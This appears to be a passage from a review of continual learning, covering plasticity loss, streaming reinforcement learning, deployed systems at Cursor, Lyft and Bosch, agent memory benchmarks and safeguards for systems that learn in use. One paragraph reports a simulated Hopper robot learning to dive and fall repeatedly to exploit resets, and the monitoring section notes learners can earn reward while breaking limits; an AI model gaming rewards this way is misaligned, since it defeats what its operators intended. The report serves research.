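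An agent can also adapt its step size continuously. The algorithm Kumar and colleagues tried on a drifting mean is a version of IDBD, which raises the step size when successive corrections point the same way and lowers it when they alternate.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) compared several remedies and found none that worked in every setting. L2 regularisation kept an 18-layer image network at near-perfect training accuracy, but a simpler four-layer network failed as fast with it as without it. Shrink and Perturb worked well on text but erratically on images. Reinitialising inactive units helped somewhat on images but did poorly on text.

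### Whether gradual change or larger models avoid the problem

Most of these experiments switch abruptly between tasks, which may exaggerate the problem. Liu and Mou trained a network on digits with random labels and repeatedly replaced the labels. Training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks when each set of labels changed all at once, but stayed close to 100% when each change was spread over 50 small steps.

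Dohare and colleagues had found plasticity loss under slow change as well. Their test flipped one bit of the input at a time, and the error still rose over 3 million examples with all six types of unit they tried. But their network had only five hidden units, so it had little spare capacity. Liu and Mou's gradual transitions also pass through a stage in which every label is equally likely, which may itself undo some of the old training. Gradual change probably helps, but these results don't show that it is enough to prevent plasticity loss.

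Size helps too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and then began again with the first. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. All the models eventually became slower learners, the smallest after the first cycle and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The decline begins after roughly

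$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

language turns, where *P* is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, after about 9 trillion.

Those predictions extrapolate far beyond the models tested, and the measured effects were small. The test also compares each model with itself after the first cycle, so a model that has lost some plasticity may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one. Models of up to 27 million parameters also became slower to learn when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so changing data weren't necessary for the decline. The usual explanations, such as growing weights, accounted for little of it. In a model with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank for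 twelve cycles while the ability to learn got worse.

### Learning from a single stream

Most deep reinforcement learning agents store their experience and replay it, partly to learn from each experience many times. In streaming reinforcement learning, the agent updates its network once after every step and then discards the experience. It needs little memory but loses replay's protection against forgetting.

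Deep networks used to be unstable when trained this way, a problem researchers call the stream barrier. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) credits recent progress to better optimisers, layer normalisation, well-chosen initial weights and eligibility traces. An eligibility trace is a fading record of how much each weight contributed to recent predictions. When a reward arrives, the agent can use the trace to correct those weights without having stored the experiences.

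Streaming agents still need a lot of experience. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), they have learned from scratch to reach with a robot arm and to steer a Roomba, but are inefficient at learning to walk on four legs or handle objects. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (*Squeezing More from the Stream*, 2026) extract more from each observation by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations. Consecutive observations are so similar that this extra training was unstable until they modified the updates. Their method outperformed earlier streaming methods on three sets of video games and needs only a few processor cores.

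### Soft actor-critic without resets

An agent can also stop improving because it no longer collects useful data. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots, trains a critic network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. It also trains a policy to choose actions with high estimates and gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions.

Wan and colleagues found that rare random resets raised SAC's final reward, measured from the level of a random policy, by 201% in a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up and by 150% for an ant robot. The reward rose by 1,384% on Swimmer, where the drifting angle was a major cause of SAC's difficulty. Resets made almost no difference when an arm had to reach a target or push an object.

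Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, looked for the cause in a harder version of the reaching task, in which the arm gets a reward only when it touches a target. Without a reset every 50 steps, the agent failed or learned much more slowly in most of the ten runs, each a million steps long. The arm often stayed still or got stuck at a joint limit.

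To find out why, they removed the bonus for varied actions and replaced the critic with a random one. The arm kept finding targets when they drew a new random critic at every step, but found none in the second half of the run when they kept the same one. A critic that has stopped changing can therefore lead the policy to repeat the same actions.

Reinitialising the networks every 5,000 to 20,000 steps didn't fully restore performance, which suggests that loss of plasticity wasn't the main problem. This isn't conclusive, because each reinitialisation also erased what the networks had learned. Layer normalisation in the critic did restore performance in simulation. So did a rule that makes the agent's actions more varied whenever its average reward over 100 steps is no higher than over the previous 100. On a real robot arm, with one run per method, the rule worked, but layer normalisation caused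 emergency stops.

Some of the simulated robots in these experiments were still reset when they fell, and the agent could exploit this. With Hopper's original reward, SAC learned to dive forward and fall repeatedly, because each reset stood the robot up again. Farrahi and Mahmood had to change the reward and add a penalty of 500 for falling.

### When an agent should forget

Old knowledge is useful only if the conditions it applies to recur. Kumar and colleagues tested this by shuffling the pixels and labels of digit images. One shuffling came back in every second task, and the others never returned. An agent with a buffer of a million examples remembered the tasks that never returned much better than an agent with a buffer of 1,000, but the two had similar average accuracy on incoming data.

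Even knowledge that will be useful again may not be worth keeping if the agent can relearn it quickly. Another agent erased its network and buffer after every task. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, it did clearly worse than an agent that kept everything, but when they lasted 20,000, it did only slightly worse. If relearning took 500 steps, it would take 25% of the shorter task and 2.5% of the longer one. With hidden layers of 10 units instead of 1,000, the agent that erased everything did better, because the other one lost plasticity.

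A mistake in these experiments was a single wrong answer and had no effect on later images. An agent that can break has a stronger reason to remember. If a skill would take 500 steps to relearn and has a 10% chance of being needed again, keeping it saves 50 steps on average. A warning about a movement that would destroy the robot may have only a 1% chance of being needed, but if the robot has a million steps left, keeping the warning saves 10,000 steps on average. A method that ranks units by recent use could discard the warning before the skill.

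## Continual learning in deployed systems and language model agents

Most experiments on forgetting and plasticity use simulated tasks or stored data. A few companies have let systems learn from live customers and published the results. Companies have little reason to publicise failures, so these accounts probably overrepresent successes.

### Code suggestions at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the underlying model on users' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

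$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gets more reward on average by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method makes suggestions that earned a high reward more likely, but it needs user responses to suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

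The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the release to 12 September 2025. If programmers made as many requests as before, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement was that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 490.

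Jackson and colleagues don't describe a controlled test. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the improvement, and the comparison doesn't show how a frozen copy of the new model would have performed over the following months.

### Driver matching at Lyft

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, provide stronger evidence. Every few seconds, Lyft's system collects the waiting ride requests and available drivers and pairs them so as to maximise the total value of the trips. A trip's value depends on its fare and on where it leaves the driver. The system estimates *V*(*s*), the amount that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After a trip of duration *d* that pays *r* and ends in state *s′*, it updates the estimate:

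$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\big)$$

Suppose the driver's starting point has an estimated value of \$100, the trip pays \$20, and the destination is worth \$90 after discounting. The trip was worth \$10 more than expected, so with a step size α of 0.1 the starting point's estimate rises to \$101. In Miami, the estimates rose around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell back within days. Lyft avoided deep networks for this task because it considered them too opaque for such a critical system.

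Lyft tested the system with a switchback experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the old and the new system. It couldn't use the new system for only half of its riders, because better matching moves drivers around the city and both halves would share those drivers. Lyft chose the system for a period at random, used the other system in the next period, and reversed the pattern in the second week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed periods of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. The batches in Arora and colleagues' algorithm likewise give the environment time to react to the current choice.

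With the new system, requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft also reports more than \$30 million a year in added revenue, based on its internal models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar test of another ride dispatcher that learns online. Driver income rose by about 1.3% across five cities, but it stayed flat or fell slightly in the smallest markets.

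Lyft's experiment was properly controlled, but the control was the old matching system, which ignored drivers' future earnings. The result therefore combines the benefit of looking ahead with the benefit of learning during deployment. To separate them, Lyft would have needed a third version that looked ahead but kept its estimates frozen. A switchback experiment also can't detect effects that build up over months, such as drivers leaving the platform, because both systems share the same drivers.

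### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Bosch has provided data for testing ReCL, a continual learning method, in predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when a machine will need attention. According to the research centre MCML, ReCL counters catastrophic forgetting by using the models themselves as memory buffers. It brought large performance gains on data from a high-volume machining process and on streaming machine data. Recorded data allow a fair comparison because every algorithm can receive the same sequence. But a factory that acted on a forecast would change the data that followed, which can't happen with a recording.

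### How language model agents carry experience forward

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Jackson and colleagues note that most providers train on static data and release a new model every few months. An agent built on such a model can still use earlier experience in several ways:

- Context. The agent keeps the record of earlier tasks in the text that the model reads at each step. This preserves every detail until the record exceeds the model's limit. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex then shorten it automatically.
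- Written memory. The agent writes notes and reads them before the next step. Notes are shorter than a full record, but they may leave out something that the agent needs later.
- Retrieval. Software stores memories outside the model and looks up those that seem relevant to the current task. The agent can't use a memory that the search misses.
- Weight updates. Further training changes the model itself. The agent no longer has to read the lesson each time, but the update can damage other skills and is harder to inspect or undo than a note.

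*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a chatbot that Bosch uses on an active production line. It answers maintenance questions by retrieving information from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about past faults. Users flag bad answers, and plant staff use the feedback to find and fill gaps in the graph. People therefore do much of the learning by recording facts for the language model to use.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to update weights without the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning often causes:

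- In self-distillation, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, one copy of the model sees a worked example and another does not. Training moves the second copy's answers towards those of the first. Because the second copy trains on answers it produced itself, its other behaviour should change less.
- Sparse memory fine-tuning, by Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the model a large table of memory slots. It updates only the slots that the new material uses much more than other text does.
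- Self-adapting language models, by Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025), write their own training examples. Reinforcement learning favours examples that improve the model's results once it has trained on them.
- Test-time training continues to adjust some weights while the model reads, so that they store part of what it has read.

These methods differ in cost. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), a sequence of three learning stages took 18.2 hours on a graphics processor with ordinary fine-tuning (\$36 at \$2 an hour), 32.2 hours with a form of test-time training (\$64) and 40.6 hours with self-distillation (\$81). The paper's own method, which improves a collection of prompts, cost about \$14. These sums are small, but a provider would have to pay them again for each customer who needed separate weights.

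Cursor's approach avoids that expense because one set of weights serves all its users. Agents that must learn about one customer's code or database still usually rely on context and external memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that continual learning is still a key challenge for the software around current models.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much such agents gain from experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these queries that it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it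 goes on. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The other tasks involve a code base, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts, poker and radio signals. In the radio task, transmitters go silent for long periods, and the agent has to remember channels it can't currently detect.

A strong model can do well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system without memory of earlier questions. If $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are its average rewards with and without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum, its normalised gain is

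$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that earns 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. For the reward column below, the researchers used a different baseline, in which GPT-5.4 without memory scores 0% and the maximum is 100%. The table shows the main comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
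|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 22.3 ± 4.1% | 25.4 ± 3.6% | \$30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 ± 7.1% | 23.9 ± 5.7% | \$39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 ± 5.7% | 18.2 ± 3.4% | \$32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 ± 9.1% | 20.1 ± 9.1% | \$18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieval (Mem0) | 15.1 ± 6.4% | 20.2 ± 5.9% | \$18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 ± 3.3% | 7.8 ± 3.0% | \$14 |
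| GPT-5.4 | Playbook (ACE) | 4.6 ± 2.7% | 8.6 ± 2.5% | \$63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −5.6 ± 4.1% | 6.2 ± 3.8% | \$15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 ± 3.4% | 9.4 ± 3.0% | \$13 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for the playbook, a set of lessons that the agent revises after each question, and for the notepad with two of the three models. With the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full context, though the intervals overlap. The conclusion doesn't clearly hold for retrieval, which produced the same gain as full context with GPT-5.4. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

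All the systems gained something on average, but they often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. A note that records a guess as a fact is like the assumption that a coin never changes, with no obvious way for later evidence to overturn it. Agents also made the opposite mistake of relying too heavily on the latest examples. Hardly any system learned anything in the outbreak task, where each study had its own confounding factors and spurious correlations seem to have misled the agents.

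The gain has two parts: how well an agent used old knowledge on the first question after a change, and how much it improved on later questions before the next change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at reusing old knowledge but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with full context carried almost nothing over from one set of conditions to the next, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

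In the database task, every agent has to spend some queries finding out how the tables work, so none can reach the maximum. Even a perfect learner would therefore gain less than four times as much as an agent with a gain of 25%. As with regret, the score depends on a comparator that may be unattainable. The task sequences are short, with at most 90 questions or scans, and the researchers tested no methods that update weights.

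### AgentCL and related benchmarks

A benchmark can also understate learning if its tasks have too little in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built sequences in which the agent can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks, and compared them with ordinary sequences that offer no such guarantee. The tasks cover coding, online research and language reasoning. Memory designs that performed similarly on ordinary sequences differed clearly in how well they used new experience on the sequences designed for reuse.

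On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. Shu and colleagues' test system, MemProbe, filters out unreliable experience before storing past interactions, insights and skills. Any memory system has to deal with unreliable experience, because an agent that stores a wrong lesson may repeat the mistake in every later task.

*ContinualSkillBench* likewise reports that working through related tasks in order generally helps, but the gain varies widely between models and subjects. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) cites FutureSim as a setting with less orderly change, where agents forecast world events from news that arrives in chronological order and so face changes that no benchmark designer planned.

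### Tuning over a whole lifetime

These benchmarks measure learning by running the same agent more than once, which an agent in the world can't do. Researchers give reinforcement learning agents a further advantage when they choose hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm such as its step size. They usually try many combinations, run each for the agent's entire life, and report the best. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) object that nobody could choose settings this way for an agent facing unforeseen changes. Settings chosen this way already fit changes the agent is supposed to meet for the first time.

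They propose tuning only on the first *k* percent of the agent's life. In one experiment from an earlier version of the paper, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, and two entries in its observations swap places every 10,000 steps. The researchers tuned DQN, a standard algorithm, on the first 100,000 steps, and its performance collapsed soon afterwards. The same happened when DQN had to balance a pole under rules that never changed, so non-stationarity can't be the whole explanation.

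Tuning on a short part of the run tends to select settings that make an agent learn fast at first. In the catching task, tuning on 1% of the run gave a step size of 0.001, while tuning on all of it gave 0.0001. With short tuning, another algorithm, SAC, learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, and did so sooner than with its default settings, but it then learned almost nothing when the task changed to running.

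The 2025 paper reports that when algorithms are tuned over the whole lifetime, they all succeed equally, which hides the differences between them. With limited tuning, methods designed for continual learning did better than standard ones. This may help explain why methods that do well in one study often do worse in another.

Even limited tuning gives an agent more than one lifetime. The researchers restart the environment for every combination of settings, and then restart it once more to run the best combination. They also have to choose *k*, and a short tuning period may contain none of the changes that matter later. An agent that adjusted its own step size would avoid both problems, and Behdin and colleagues recommend research in that direction.

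### Jelly Bean World and Agar.io

Jelly Bean World is an endless grid of coloured items that the agent can collect, with no episodes or resets. In Mesbahi and colleagues' version, the reward for some items switches between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, and the agent sees only the 11 by 11 squares around it. They tuned DQN on 20% of a 1.5-million-step run, long enough for it to experience both reward schemes once. The tuned agent did well early on but worse over its whole life.

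Researchers have also turned the online game Agar.io into a test environment for continual learning. A player controls a cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells. Larger cells move more slowly, so the agent's own success changes the effects of its actions. This kind of change is more natural than a reward that flips on a schedule.

Neither Jelly Bean World nor Agar.io tests how an agent copes with permanent harm. An agent in Jelly Bean World can always walk on to new items, and a player in Agar.io who gets eaten starts again as a small cell. Average reward is therefore a reasonable score in both, as it is in the mushroom world of *Forager*.

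### Missing and misleading feedback

A deployed system that learns from its users needs feedback that reflects what they want. Programmers' acceptance of code suggestions is quick and plentiful feedback, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that optimising for it can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to measure how much of the text accepted from Copilot stays in the final code. Its newer model increased that amount by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Retained text takes longer to measure than acceptance because a programmer may delete a suggestion well after accepting it.

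A system may also get no feedback on some of its choices. Cursor Tab receives no response to a suggestion it doesn't show, just as a bandit player doesn't see what the other machines would have paid. If it stops making a certain kind of suggestion, it can't learn that programmers have begun to want it. Varying its choices somewhat at random prevents this, but also produces more unwanted suggestions.

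Bosch's chatbot illustrates how missing feedback can hide errors. Users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers. If users had flagged only half of the wrong answers, the true error rate would be 7.5%. A system that treated every unflagged answer as correct would learn to repeat the errors that users overlook.

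Behdin and colleagues point to agents that learn a model of the reward and use it when the real reward is unavailable. Such a model can become outdated, and the agent then has no direct way to notice. The agent could instead ask a person, as the agents with mentors do, which gives it new evidence but takes the person's time.

### The dispute over learning after release

Engineers can test a fixed model thoroughly before release, but a model that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version they tested. Cursor's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours leaves little time to test each version thoroughly. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trust an algorithm that changes itself in real time. An early version of Lyft's system often recommended poor matches because it left out details of the marketplace. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in manufactured goods,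 warns that continual systems can accumulate errors if nobody monitors changes in production.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as conditions change. They suggest that continual learning might let a system adopt new safety rules without the need to train a new model from scratch. They also cite research on agents that behave cautiously when observations are unfamiliar, which suggests that an agent can be both adaptive and cautious.

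Both arguments describe real risks. Which is greater depends on how fast conditions change compared with the time needed for testing, and on how much harm a mistake does. A bad code suggestion from Cursor wastes a moment, and a bad match at Lyft means a longer wait. Both companies also get feedback within seconds or hours and make so many decisions that single errors hardly matter. Their success is weak evidence about how continual learning would work in a robot or a power grid, where the harm from one error may be permanent.

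A language model agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. An agent that has collected notes for a year may act differently from the same model with an empty memory, which is usually the version that engineers test. The stale beliefs in Continual Learning Bench arose without any change to the weights. An operator who chooses a fixed model for safety therefore has to test and monitor the agent's memory too.

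### Safeguards for systems that learn in use

Operators can separate learning from acting. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a live model that makes decisions while a second copy adapts to new data. The copy takes over only after passing validation. Users always get a tested version, but it lags behind the world by as long as validation takes. The tests must include recent conditions, or they will favour whichever model best fits past ones.

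Switchback experiments extend testing into live use by alternating between versions of a system over successive periods. They show whether a new version causes an improvement, which comparing this month with last month can't do. They suit systems that recover quickly between periods. If one version permanently damages the environment, the other has to run in that damaged environment too, and the comparison may make both look equally bad.

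Monitoring has to cover rewards, incoming data and any safety limits, because a learner can earn more reward while breaking a limit that the reward doesn't include. *InCLAD* recommends regular audits on recent production data and human checks. Behdin and colleagues also advise developers to deliberately disturb rewards and observations before release and see how the learner responds. These tests can show that a system is fragile, but only under the kinds of change that the developers thought of.

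If monitoring reveals a problem, the operator can switch to a fallback policy that no longer learns. The fallback needs regular tests because it also becomes outdated as conditions change. Restoring an old model does not undo the effects of the agent's earlier actions. An operator can delete a coding agent's mistaken notes and return to last month's weights, but the faulty code the agent wrote will still be in use.
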